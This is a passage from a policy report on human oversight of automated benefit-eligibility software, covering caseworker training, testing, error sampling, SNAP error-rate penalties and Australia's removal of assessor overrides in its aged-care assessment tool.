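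A trained reviewer works through these questions:

1. What period does each income figure cover? The system's $2,600 is exactly a third of $7,800, so it is an average for January to March. The pay stub is from May.
2. Is the pay stub typical? She subtracts $7,800 from the $10,500 earned so far this year. That leaves $2,700 for the six weeks since the end of March, or three payments of $900.
3. What is the monthly income now? With 26 payments a year, it is $900 × 26 ÷ 12 = $1,950, which is $250 below the limit.
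4. Could something else explain the difference? There might be a second job, or the low pay might be about to end. She phones the applicant, who says that her employer cut her hours for good on 1 April, and the employer confirms it.
5. Who else might this affect? The software could overstate the income of anyone whose pay has fallen since the last quarterly report, so she reports the problem as well as correcting the case.

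An untrained reviewer may also notice that the applicant's document and the official record show different figures, but he doesn't investigate further. He assumes that the official record is more reliable or that she has hidden a second job, and he accepts the refusal.

The trainer should add a similar file in which the software's decision is right. If the year-to-date figure were $11,700, the woman would have earned $3,900 in six weeks, or about $2,817 a month. The $900 would then come from an unusually low fortnight, perhaps because she was ill. Someone who had learned only to distrust the software would wrongly approve her. This is worth testing because, in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did but were no more likely to accept correct advice.

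The order of the practice files also matters. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, supposedly from an AI, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A practice set in which errors appear after a run of correct results would be closer to real work than one with an error in every file. The trainer should also give the right answer after each file, as Jones and colleagues did.

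Agencies should track how many errors staff catch and how many correct results they wrongly dispute. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. If benefit reviewers did equally well on 1,000 results, of which 50 were wrong, they would catch 22 errors and dispute 95 correct results, so about 81% of their disputes would be mistaken.

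This is consistent with a common objection to human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research in which people typically misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice. The practice file partly addresses this objection by training staff who doubt a result to check the documents before they change it.

### Faults that staff cannot see

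Critics can also object that training shifts the blame to caseworkers. An agency that has taught its staff to look for errors may blame a caseworker for a wrong result even if the cause was code she could not inspect. For example, when TennCare's system failed to load the markers for disabled adult children, a file could look complete without them.

Training helps only with errors that are visible in the file or that a question to the applicant would reveal. An agency could estimate how common these are by reviewing past mistakes. If 40 of every 100 errors left some sign in the file, and training raised the proportion of those that staff catch from 40% to 60%, it would prevent eight more errors out of every 100. Reviewers would still not see the 60 that left no sign.

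Caseworkers may not be responsible for fixing every error they can see. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue, for example, that if software regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should correct the software instead of expecting front-line staff to adjust every case. A fair training course would tell staff which faults the agency does not expect them to catch.

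### Staff turnover and loss of skill

Chen and colleagues note that skilled caseworkers are costly to train and hard to keep. If 30% of an office's staff leave each year, 49% of those who attended a course at the system's launch will still be there two years later (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Their replacements need the same course, updated with the faults the agency has found since.

New staff may gain the most from a tool's correct answers and lose the most from its wrong ones. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to automation bias and recommends teaching them about AI's limits early. The inexperienced radiologists also did worst when the suggestions were wrong. Both findings come from medicine, but a new caseworker who has never calculated an income by hand is probably in a similar position.

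Automation can take away the practice that teaches staff to recognise errors. If software decides the simplest 800 of an office's 1,000 monthly cases, new caseworkers start with the 200 hardest and may never learn what a normal case looks like. Experienced staff may also get slower and less sure of the rules. How quickly this happens in benefits offices is unknown.

An agency could preserve some of the skill by having staff decide a few routine cases without seeing the software's result. If it set aside 2% of the 800 simple cases and each took half an hour, the whole office would spend eight hours a month on them. New caseworkers could do most of these cases, with an experienced colleague checking their answers.

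## Tools for finding errors before a decision takes effect

Even a well-trained caseworker cannot check a calculation that the software doesn't show. Florida's Medicaid software, for example, deletes the income test behind a rejection. A screen that showed the calculation would help caseworkers check individual cases. To find a fault that repeats in thousands of cases, an agency also has to test the software and check samples of its decisions.

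### Showing the facts and the rule

Suppose the software rejects a mother who earns $1,800 a month and pays $150 of it into a retirement plan. If the screen says only "over income", the caseworker has nothing to check. A more useful screen would list:

- Income counted: $1,800, from a wage database that records gross pay
- Pre-tax deductions: none on file
- Income limit: $1,700
- What would change the result: deductions of more than $100 a month

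The last line tells the caseworker what to ask. If the mother then mentions her retirement plan, she qualifies.

Some evidence supports this kind of display, since a tool that cited the relevant documents helped reviewers of court judgments. But a display can also make a wrong result more convincing. For example, a Robodebt screen could have shown that A$26,000 divided by 26 fortnights is A$1,000. The arithmetic is correct, so only someone who knew that the man had worked for half the year would have objected. An explanation helps most when staff have something to compare it with, such as a payslip.

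Quoting a rule can similarly mislead staff, because the rule may be real but not answer the question. For Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, researchers gave state policy manuals to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. When they asked who could get SNAP in Georgia, the model listed conditions such as being 53 to 59 years old, already receiving SNAP and volunteering for the state's work programme. These conditions seem to come from passages about work rules, so a caseworker who checked would probably find them in the manual, but they don't decide who is eligible. A citation should therefore open the whole passage, including the part that says whom the rule covers.

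Software can also point out where two sources disagree. In the Colorado unemployment trial, one model listed topics to follow up, including conflicts between the worker's account and the employer's. On average, adjudicators wrote equally good questions with and without it. But two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and quality reviewers strongly preferred the questions these two wrote with its help. Magesh and colleagues found that these two wrote weaker questions than other adjudicators without the tool, but equally good ones with it. Two people are too few to prove much, but an agency could test whether such suggestions help its weaker adjudicators most.

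### Confidence scores and holds

A confidence score is the software's estimate of how likely its result is to be correct. If the scores are reliable, about 900 of every 1,000 results marked "90%" will be correct. An agency can test the scores by re-deciding a sample of cases at each confidence level.

The evidence on whether such scores help reviewers is mixed. In the trial with red, amber and green ratings, doctors made better diagnoses, but the ratings may not have been the cause. In a benefits office, the three language models behind such ratings might all read the same outdated wage record and produce the same wrong income. A model's estimate of its own reliability can also be wrong. Digital Government Hub reports that chatbots often gave wrong answers about SNAP and Medicaid in a confident tone, and cites research in which some models did this even when asked how certain they were. Software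 with fixed rules usually gives no estimate of its reliability, even when it applies a wrong formula.

An agency can avoid relying on scores by holding every adverse result. Approvals take effect at once, while refusals, cuts and closures wait until a person has checked them. Suppose a state processes 100,000 renewals a month and the software would end benefits in 8,000 of them:

- Checking time: 8,000 × 15 minutes = 2,000 hours, or about 13 full-time staff
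- Wrongful closures, if 5% are wrong: 400
- Closures prevented, if staff catch half of the errors: 200
- Staff time for each closure prevented: 10 hours

Keeping a family from losing food aid or insulin for months is probably worth ten hours of work. But holds also mean that people who no longer qualify stay on the programme longer, and that applicants whom the software would refuse wait longer for an answer.

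The agency must also decide what happens if staff don't review a held case in time. If the software closes the case anyway, as Texas's did when renewal forms hadn't been processed, the hold won't protect people when the office is overwhelmed. It is safer to continue the benefit until someone has reviewed the case.

### Testing before launch and after every change

Before launch, policy staff can write fictional cases and work out the right answers by hand. Programmers then run the cases through the software. Each of these would have targeted a fault that later harmed real people:

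| Test case | Correct result | Where the software failed |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who gave birth three months ago, in a state that covers mothers for 12 months | Cover continues | Florida |
| A man disabled since childhood whose Social Security through a parent has risen | The software ignores that income | Tennessee |
| A man who worked from January to June and claimed benefits from July to December | No debt | Australia |

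Test cases have to go through the whole process. In Tennessee, one of the faults was that the marker for a disabled adult child never loaded from older records. A tester who typed in the marker might have seen the right result and missed the fault. A proper test would start with a record from the old system and end with the notice the person receives.

An agency can also run the old and new systems side by side, with only the old system's results taking effect. Suppose they agree on 9,700 of 10,000 cases. Staff re-decide the other 300 and find that the new system was wrong in 120 and the old one in 180. The new system made fewer errors, but if 90 of its 120 errors affect disabled adults, the agency should fix those errors before launch. Staff should also check some of the 9,700, because both systems may have made the same mistake.

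Arkansas did not project how much its algorithm would cut home care. Running the algorithm on existing clients and comparing the results with their current hours would have shown who was about to lose care. Australia made a comparison of this kind before Robodebt but went ahead despite the result.

Amanda Renteria, who runs the civic-technology nonprofit Code for America, told Axios that states should try a system in small counties first and watch for sharp falls in eligibility. A staged launch limits harm only if the agency is willing to stop. Indiana started with 12 counties but added 47 more within about seven months and halted the expansion only later.

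The agency needs to repeat its tests after each change, because an update can break something that used to work. It can keep every test case for reuse and add a new one whenever staff confirm an error. In Texas, an automatic update wrongly removed the disabled woman from her programme, and the next update removed her again. If the state had added her case to its tests after the first error, staff would have had a warning before the second.

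Once a system is live, an alarm can compare each month's closures with the usual number. It needs to do this for separate groups. Suppose a state has a million enrollees and normally closes 30,000 cases a month. A fault then closes an extra 2,000 cases in a group of 10,000 disabled workers:

- Statewide: closures rise from 30,000 to 32,000, or 7%
- Disabled workers: closures rise from 300 to 2,300, or 667%

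Ordinary variation could explain the statewide rise but not the rise among disabled workers. The agency also needs an alarm for refused applications, because closures don't include people who were never enrolled.

Staff cannot tell from a fall in enrolment alone what caused it. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) reports that the number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. Unemployment rose slightly over the same period, so a stronger economy probably doesn't explain the fall. But Congress had tightened the eligibility rules, so some of these households were no longer eligible. To distinguish them from households that lost aid by mistake, staff would have to decide a sample of the closed cases again.

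### Hazard analysis of a Dutch benefits tool

Tests find errors that somebody has thought to look for. Hazard analysis is a way of working out what else could go wrong, including mistakes by the people around the software. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* applied a method from industrial safety, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to Avola, a rule-based tool that advises caseworkers on welfare claims in a Dutch city. The city lists Avola in its algorithm register, a public website describing 18 automated systems that it uses. The method has four steps:

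1. Name the losses to prevent. In this case, one was the refusal of benefits to someone who qualifies.
2. Map who controls what and how they learn about problems. Caseworkers decide claims with Avola's advice, a contractor maintains the software, and complaints can alert the city to mistakes.
3. List unsafe actions, including failures to act. A caseworker might accept a wrong recommendation.
4. Work out how an unsafe action could combine with other conditions to cause a loss.

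Eight people from the city administration, an ombudsman's office and civil-society groups took part in the research. One of the ombudsman's staff pointed out that Avola, the software that recommends decisions to caseworkers, might use out-of-date personal data. The researchers then traced how such an error could go uncorrected. Avola could recommend a refusal, and the caseworker could accept it because the software supposedly just applies the law. If the applicant complains, the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the file. If ten caseworkers each receive one complaint about the same fault, nobody may realise that the complaints are connected, so nobody asks the contractor to fix it.

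The researchers also found gaps in the city's own checks. The register states that the city assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but not what it found. The rights assessment, which the city let the researchers read, mentions "legal tests" of the software without describing them. It says that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city cannot know that errors are marginal if it doesn't count them. An ombudsman investigating a wrongful denial, or a group preparing a lawsuit, would find little evidence in these documents.

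The analysis describes possible failures but gives no error rate. The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they did not interview its developers, who may test it thoroughly. But the analysis suggests cheap improvements. For example, the city could record which rule each complaint concerns and review the totals every month.

### How many cases to check

To learn how often a system is wrong, an agency has to draw cases at random and re-decide them. If a fault affects a share *p* of all cases, the chance that a random sample of *n* cases contains at least one of them is:

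1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault affects 1% of cases, each randomly drawn case has a 99% chance of being unaffected. The chance that all 300 cases in a sample are unaffected is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. For any other small fault rate *p*, a sample of about 3/*p* cases gives the same 95% chance.

Faults in small groups are much harder to find this way. Suppose an error affects 2% of disabled workers, who make up 1% of the caseload. It then affects only 0.02% of all cases:

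- Sampling from everyone: 3 ÷ 0.0002 = 15,000 cases
- Sampling only disabled workers: 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150 cases

An agency that knows which groups have unusual rules can therefore save a great deal of work by sampling each of them separately.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 40%, they will spot a fault that affects 1% of cases in only 0.4% of them, and the agency will need to review about 750 cases instead of 300. Reviewers must also work from the original documents, because re-running the software would repeat its mistake. If they find no errors in 300 cases, the error rate is probably below 1%, but it may not be zero.

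An error that affects many cases may look like an isolated mistake in any one of them. A reviewer who finds a wrong income figure should search for other cases with the same feature, such as a drop in pay since the last wage report.

### How SNAP counts errors

SNAP has one of the largest systems for checking benefit decisions. Each year, states review a random sample of households that receive SNAP. Federal reviewers then check part of the sample again and combine the results, according to the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026). AEI's *How fixing SNAP's payment error rate formula would change state cost shares*, from a conservative think tank, gives the formula:

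payment error rate = total of the differences between what households got and what they should have got ÷ total benefits paid

Small differences do not count. The threshold was $57 in fiscal year 2025 and $58 in 2026, according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025).

The national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). In *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, Bergh and Rosenbaum (2026) split this into 9.28% for overpayments and 1.33% for underpayments. They work at the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a research institute that opposes the 2025 law. They also report that errors by state agencies, not recipients, accounted for more than half of the money overpaid in 2023.

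These sums don't include households that wrongly get nothing. SNAP covers such cases with a separate case and procedural error rate, based on reviews of households whose benefits a state refused, ended or suspended. USDA's *Case and Procedural Error Rates (CAPER) Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81%, with rates ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

These alarming numbers are easy to misread. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, and FRAC (2026) treats a rate above 50% as proof that a state wrongly denied or cut off more than half of the eligible people. But the rate also counts cases in which the decision was right and the paperwork was wrong. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the 2023 figure of 44.5%:

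| What reviewers found in 2023 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The decision itself was wrong | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was unclear | 15% |
| The state acted late | 13% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |

One case can have several problems, so the rows overlap. The best published estimate of wrongful refusals and closures is therefore 17%, which is still high. The notice errors matter too, because a family that does not understand a refusal may not challenge it.

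The 17% leaves out some people who should have received help. FRAC reports that if an applicant cannot get through to the office for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for "failure to complete interview". CBPP's *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process, rather than for being ineligible. Both organisations campaign for easier access, but a missed interview doesn't show what a family earns.

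### Whether the 2025 penalties ignore wrongful denials

From October 2027, most states will have to pay a share of SNAP benefits based on their payment error rate. The share is 5% for error rates from 6% to just under 8%, 10% for rates from 8% to just under 10%, and 15% for rates of 10% or more. The error rate for denials and closures doesn't affect the share.

A hypothetical state could profit from turning eligible people away. It pays out $100 million a year, of which $8.2 million is in error. Its rate is 8.2%, so it owes 10%, or $10 million. The state then demands so much proof from self-employed people that all of them drop out. They had received $10 million, including $3 million in errors:

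- New payments: $100 million − $10 million = $90 million
- New errors: $8.2 million − $3 million = $5.2 million
- New error rate: 5.2 ÷ 90 = 5.8%
- New bill: $0

The state saves $10 million even though most of the people it drove out of the program may have qualified. FRAC points out that the state's payment error rate would be zero if it refused everyone.

A wrongful denial may create work and embarrassment for a state, but an overpayment can now cost it millions of dollars. States whose denial error rate exceeds the national average must submit an improvement plan, and people who lose benefits can appeal or sue. The federal government also used to pay bonuses to states that did well on measures including this one, but Congress ended them in 2018. New Mexico still set a goal of a 1% denial error rate for 2025 (New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report*). Its latest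 rate in the federal table was 53.56%.

It is less certain how many wrongful denials the new penalties have caused. The national rate was already 23% in 2016 and 38% in 2018, so much of the rise came before the bonuses ended. Even the most recent results predate the 2025 law, so they cannot show how states have responded to it.

States' actions since then are worrying. Arizona refused applicants who could not prove who lived in their home, apparently even when it had no reason to doubt them, though it later dropped the rule. The number of people receiving SNAP there fell by more than half in ten months. Bergh and Rosenbaum link this to the penalties, but also note that Arizona had laid off hundreds of eligibility workers. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew twice as often. Such measures may prevent some overpayments, but they also give eligible families more chances to lose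 aid over a missing document.

AEI's *Why Congress shouldn't change SNAP's new payment error approach* defends the penalties, arguing that many errors are correctable mistakes and that states now have a financial reason to correct them. New Jersey showed that large reductions are possible when it cut its payment error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, mostly before the law took effect. Improving accuracy and protecting access are compatible, but the penalties depend only on payment accuracy. Congress could add a penalty for wrongly refusing or ending benefits, using the measure that stood at 17% in 2023, preferably without the notice errors so that a state could not avoid the penalty just by improving its letters.

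The penalties also depend partly on luck. Suppose a state checks 1,000 households and its true error rate is 6%. If the rate were simply the share of households with an error, the measured rate would usually fall between about 4.5% and 7.5%. The state might owe nothing or 5% of its benefits for the same quality of work. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that these random swings will change states' bills considerably from year to year. The new penalty doesn't allow for this uncertainty, unlike an older federal penalty that is still in force, according to The Hamilton Project's edition of their study.

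States with the highest error rates get more time before they have to pay. The cut-off is 13.33%, so New Jersey would have qualified at its old rate of 14.33%. Because its rate has improved, it may instead owe about $100 million.

### AI that looks for errors

According to U.S. Digital Response's *Is This Working?*, the official error rate is a poor guide to whether a new check is working because it comes from a small sample and arrives two or three months late. The group recommends that staff review more cases but look only at the details most likely to be wrong, such as income or rent. Software can help choose them.

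Michigan's health department is trying a tool that is meant to scan every case before payment and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review only a relatively small number of cases by hand. The tool uses Google's Vertex AI platform, and a separate tool reads payslips and other documents into the system. The department told Michigan Advance that employees still make all the decisions.

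Michigan has a strong financial motive to reduce payment errors. Its payment error rate was 9.89% in 2025, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate that the state would owe about $300 million in the first year of the penalties. Lowering the rate below 8% would halve that amount.

So far the state has published too little to show whether the tool works. One rough check would be to compare the errors it finds with the amount one would expect. Suppose it scans 10,000 cases in which households receive an average of $300 a month. At Michigan's error rate, a single month's payments would contain about $297,000 in errors:

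10,000 × $300 × 9.89% ≈ $297,000

If the tool found only $100,000, it would be missing about two-thirds of the expected errors. The comparison would be rough because the cases might not be typical. Some of the $100,000 might be correct payments that the tool flagged by mistake, so the state would need to publish a false-alarm rate as well.

Payment errors are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of flags should be false alarms than in a fraud system such as Michigan's MiDAS. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 cases contain an error, and a tool catches 70% of them but also flags 10% of the correct cases:

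- Correct flags: 150 × 70% = 105
- False alarms: 850 × 10% = 85
- Share of flags that are wrong: 85 ÷ 190 = 45%

A caseworker can handle 85 false alarms if she treats each flag as a reason to check a document. But Knezek also said that the tool targets cases "most likely for fraud", and staff who hear that may treat a family whose payslip was misread as suspects.

Michigan has described the tool only as a check on payments. Unless the state also runs it on refused applications, the tool will find overpayments and underpayments but miss people who were wrongly refused benefits. Michigan's error rate for denials and closures was 49.83% in 2024. To measure the tool's accuracy, staff could redo the decisions in random samples of flagged payments, unflagged payments and refusals without seeing the tool's results.

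Language models might also catch mistakes earlier, when programmers turn policy into code. In 2024 the researchers behind *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested how well GPT-4o summarised eligibility rules. They gave it official documents on SNAP in six states and Medicaid in six, and asked 19 questions about each. Two reviewers scored the 228 answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for SNAP:

| State | Accuracy | Completeness |
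|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 4.84 | 3.00 |
| California | 4.16 | 3.16 |
| Georgia | 4.26 | 1.74 |
| Michigan | 4.32 | 1.95 |
| Pennsylvania | 4.68 | 2.47 |
| Texas | 4.21 | 2.32 |

Most of what the model wrote was correct, but it left out a lot. The results for Medicaid were similar. In eligibility software, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement. Code that includes the right income limit but omits the exception for disabled workers will wrongly refuse them. The model also confused the criteria for different groups, and sometimes emphasised recent policies while overlooking older ones that still applied.

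The reviewers were not experts in the states' policies. Language models have also improved greatly since 2024, so a current model would probably score higher. In the same project, chatbots without the official documents gave more complete answers when the researchers asked about one condition at a time. The researchers concluded that models could help turn policy into code, but people still had to supply outside knowledge and check the results wherever the logic was complex.

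An agency could have a model write a second version of the code for a new rule, using the same policy as the agency's own team but without seeing the team's code. Staff then run both versions on the same test cases and investigate every difference. If the team's code ends a mother's coverage after two months and the model's code ends it after 12, staff need to reread the law. This comparison will not catch a mistake that both versions share, so the agency still needs test cases with answers that people have worked out by hand.

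## Authority to override a result or stop a system

A caseworker who finds an error can prevent harm only if she has the authority to act on it. Colleen Taylor understood what was wrong with Robodebt, but she could not stop it. Authority over an automated system can mean any of four powers:

| Power | What it changes | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an input | A fact in one case, after which the software runs again | A caseworker or assessor |
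| Override a result | The decision in one case, whatever the software calculated | A caseworker, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |
| Pause a class of decisions | Every decision of one kind, such as closures for missing forms | Senior managers or a court |
| Switch the system off | All of its decisions | The head of the agency, a minister, the legislature or a court |

When the software has the wrong income for a family, staff can fix the error by correcting the input, but when it has the right facts and its rules ignore something important, they must override the result. Neither fix helps the other people harmed by a system-wide fault. To protect them, somebody has to pause that kind of decision until programmers find the cause. Switching off the whole system would also stop the things it does well, such as automatically renewing Medicaid for people who still qualify.

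Formal authority to override a result isn't always enough. In Texas, a hearing officer ordered the state to restore a disabled woman's coverage within ten days, but staff said computer problems kept them from doing so for months.

### What discourages people from using these powers

Suppose a caseworker has to finish 16 cases a day, at half an hour each. She doubts the software's result in one case and spends an extra 90 minutes phoning the employer, writing down her reasons and getting her supervisor's approval. She finishes 13 cases that day, so she seems to have done worse if her manager counts only finished cases. Targets had a similar effect in Indiana, where call-centre operators recommended early denials to make their work look more timely.

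Staff may also avoid overrides because only disagreement needs an explanation. In the software Australia uses for home care, for example, an assessor who overrides a result has to choose a new one, pick a reason from a list and write a description. An agency needs those reasons, but it could make the burden more equal by also asking for a short explanation in a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the result.

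Managers have reasons not to pause a system, since a pause creates a backlog, forgoes savings that may already be in the budget and amounts to admitting a fault. The cost of a pause also appears in the accounts, while managers may never learn of the cases that were wrongly closed. Yet that cost may be small compared with the harm a pause prevents. Suppose a fault wrongly closes the cases of 2,000 disabled workers in a month, on top of 300 correct closures. If coverage costs $800 per person a month, pausing all closures in that group for a month costs $240,000 for the 300 people who no longer qualify, or $120 for each of the 2,000 people it protects.

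Australian agencies used automated processes to cancel the income support of some unemployed people who had not met their obligations. Officials paused these cancellations in 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman later found they had been unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework*. Parliament had changed the law, but the agencies had not made sure their processes and computer systems matched it.

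An agency could make such pauses easier by agreeing on a trigger in advance. For example, it could require a named manager to stop closures within a day if reviewers find that more than 5% of a random sample were wrong. Switching a system off takes more preparation, because somebody has to take over its work. Michigan had laid off nearly all its fraud investigators when it introduced MiDAS, so it could not simply have gone back to the old method.

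### Australia's home-care assessments

Australia no longer lets the staff who assess older people for its home-care programme, Support at Home, override a result. Most assessors work for outside organisations under government contract, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor asks the older person about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An assessment can take up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and about 24% take place by phone.

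One algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight Support at Home funding levels, which ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began. It can also direct them to a more basic programme or find them ineligible. A separate algorithm sets their priority in the Support at Home queue. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, then checks the assessment and approves the result.

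The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, has released internal papers that describe how the funding algorithm works. It considers:

1. what the person can and cannot do
2. how well their existing help meets those needs
3. "compounding factors", which make their situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

In an October 2025 email, an official said the government's published rules set out the first two steps but not the equations behind the third. The algorithm also ignores the assessor's free-text notes. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the assessor uses these notes to write the person's support plan, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

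This method seems to have failed in a case described by Senator David Pocock. A man with very poor sight could reach his toilet because he knew the layout of his house, but he could not see whether things were dirty or which medicines he was taking. The algorithm treated him as mobile and continent and gave him level two. Pocock said any experienced clinician would have chosen level four, which was worth about A$14,000 a year more. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that the man's daughter moved in and was using up her long-service leave while he waited for a new assessment.

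This is a politician's account of one case, and nobody had yet confirmed the right level. But it shows why correcting inputs may not be enough. The man could get to the toilet, so an assessor who checked that answer would have found nothing to change.

### How assessors lost the override

When the government tested an early version of the tool in 2022, with actors playing older people, assessors could override the result. Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department still promised an override in its early guidance.

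The department planned to issue a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began. It prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations to explain that assessors now had to accept the level the software produced. The legal basis was section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level and, in the department's view, does not allow assessors to choose a different one. The government writes these rules, so it could have written them to keep the override.

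Taylor Fry, a consulting firm the department hired to review data from 22,002 trial assessments in 2023, had assumed a more cautious approach. It judged mainly whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions, and said it was prudent to do this for a period before the system directly affected funding. It did not examine whether the algorithm would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also noted that assessors had rarely used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial.

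The department says it used over 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm. But Rintoul reports that no outside professional checked the final algorithm's results before launch. Blair Comley, the head of the department, said it was difficult to tell how closely the final version matched the one the department had tested, but that there was "a very significant line of sight" between them. The department could have tested the final version by asking clinicians to assess a few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's results, then comparing their assessments with those results.

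### What staff can still change

The department's manuals and guides leave staff some room:

- An assessor can correct answers before submitting the assessment. Since mid-2026, a delegate who finds errors can also return it to the assessor, but only once.
- For 42 days after a decision, a delegate can ask the department to correct an error.
- An assessor can recommend a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a care home.
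- If the software gives a lower level than the person already has, the assessor should recommend the existing level.

Assessors cannot use hardship or other unusual circumstances as grounds for raising the level. There is no exception for Indigenous Australians, although the department encourages assessors to use culturally appropriate tests.

The software still lets an assessor replace one level with another. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 7* warns assessors that they "must not" do this and delegates that they must not approve it. Its sample screens show an assessor raising a client from level one to level four because of "higher level service needs".

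The ban therefore depends on instructions and supervision. The department said it would monitor overrides from November 2025 and, as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations, discuss with them any overrides that broke the new guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Even so, an organisation that depends on a government contract has a strong reason to tell its staff not to override.

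Senator Pocock asked officials what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that they provide "a point of check and balance" by making sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. A delegate can therefore catch a wrong answer in the tool but has to approve the result even if she thinks it is clinically wrong.

### The government's case for consistency

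Greg Pugh, who runs home support at the department, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20–25% of home-care packages were at the highest of the four old levels, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. Some places have older or sicker populations, but a difference this large probably also reflects the assessors' judgement. If the budget is limited, giving one person more than they need can leave someone else waiting.

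The government's other main figure, A$4 billion, is weaker. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae has defended the reforms by saying that this amount was wrongly allocated under the old system, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Pugh described it as money that people had not spent. Some of them may have received more than they needed, but others may have been unable to find a carer or may have been saving for a time when they would need more help.

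Assessors also still use their judgement when the override is removed, because the answers depend on it. Two assessors may disagree about whether a woman needs "some" help with washing or "a lot", especially over the phone. An assessor who expects an unfairly low level may also be tempted to choose the more serious answer. An override would have given the department a record of the assessor's reasons, but an exaggerated answer gives it a false record of the woman's needs, which will mislead anyone who later uses the data to improve the algorithm.

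Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* goes too far in arguing that errors compound across the 11 clinical tests the IAT combines. If each test were right 95% of the time and the result depended on all 11, it would be right only 57% of the time (0.95^11). But assessors use only the tests a person needs, and if the algorithm adds up scores, a mistake in one direction can cancel a mistake in the other. The article's more serious point is that nobody has studied how well these assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them afterwards.

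### Requests for review

Between November 2025 and early June 2026, people asked the department to review 989 decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about ten times as many per month. Some of the increase may come from publicity or people's unfamiliarity with the new programme, so the increase does not show that errors became ten times as common.

The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June, Liao reports:

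| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The published categories add up to only 541, which leaves 65 requests unexplained. The department changed 132 (59%) of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed. That is a high proportion, but it is not the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have received a wrong result.

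The figures could also miss many errors. An older person with dementia and no relatives nearby may never ask for a review, and the 215 people who withdrew may have given up, died or received a new assessment instead. The Medical Republic reported a lower rate of change from the earlier hearing, 24 of the first 181 finalised reviews (13%). By June, the rate across all 606 finalised requests was 22%.

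### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate inquiry

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating the IAT in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. Critics writing for Open Forum wanted the government to pause the algorithm until the investigation ended. A complete pause would have been risky without other staff or rules to replace the algorithm. In October 2025, about 113,000 people were waiting for an assessment and had waited an average of 53.5 days. The government could instead have kept the algorithm and let delegates depart from its result, which is closer to what Taylor Fry had assumed.

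Opposition senator Anne Ruston proposed a bill to make that change. Under the bill, the tool would work "in a supporting capacity only", and assessors could record a different result based on their professional judgement (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*). Anyone assessed since November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong could also get a new assessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, with only the governing Labor party against it. To become law, it would also have to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

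The Ombudsman reported on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) sets out the main findings:

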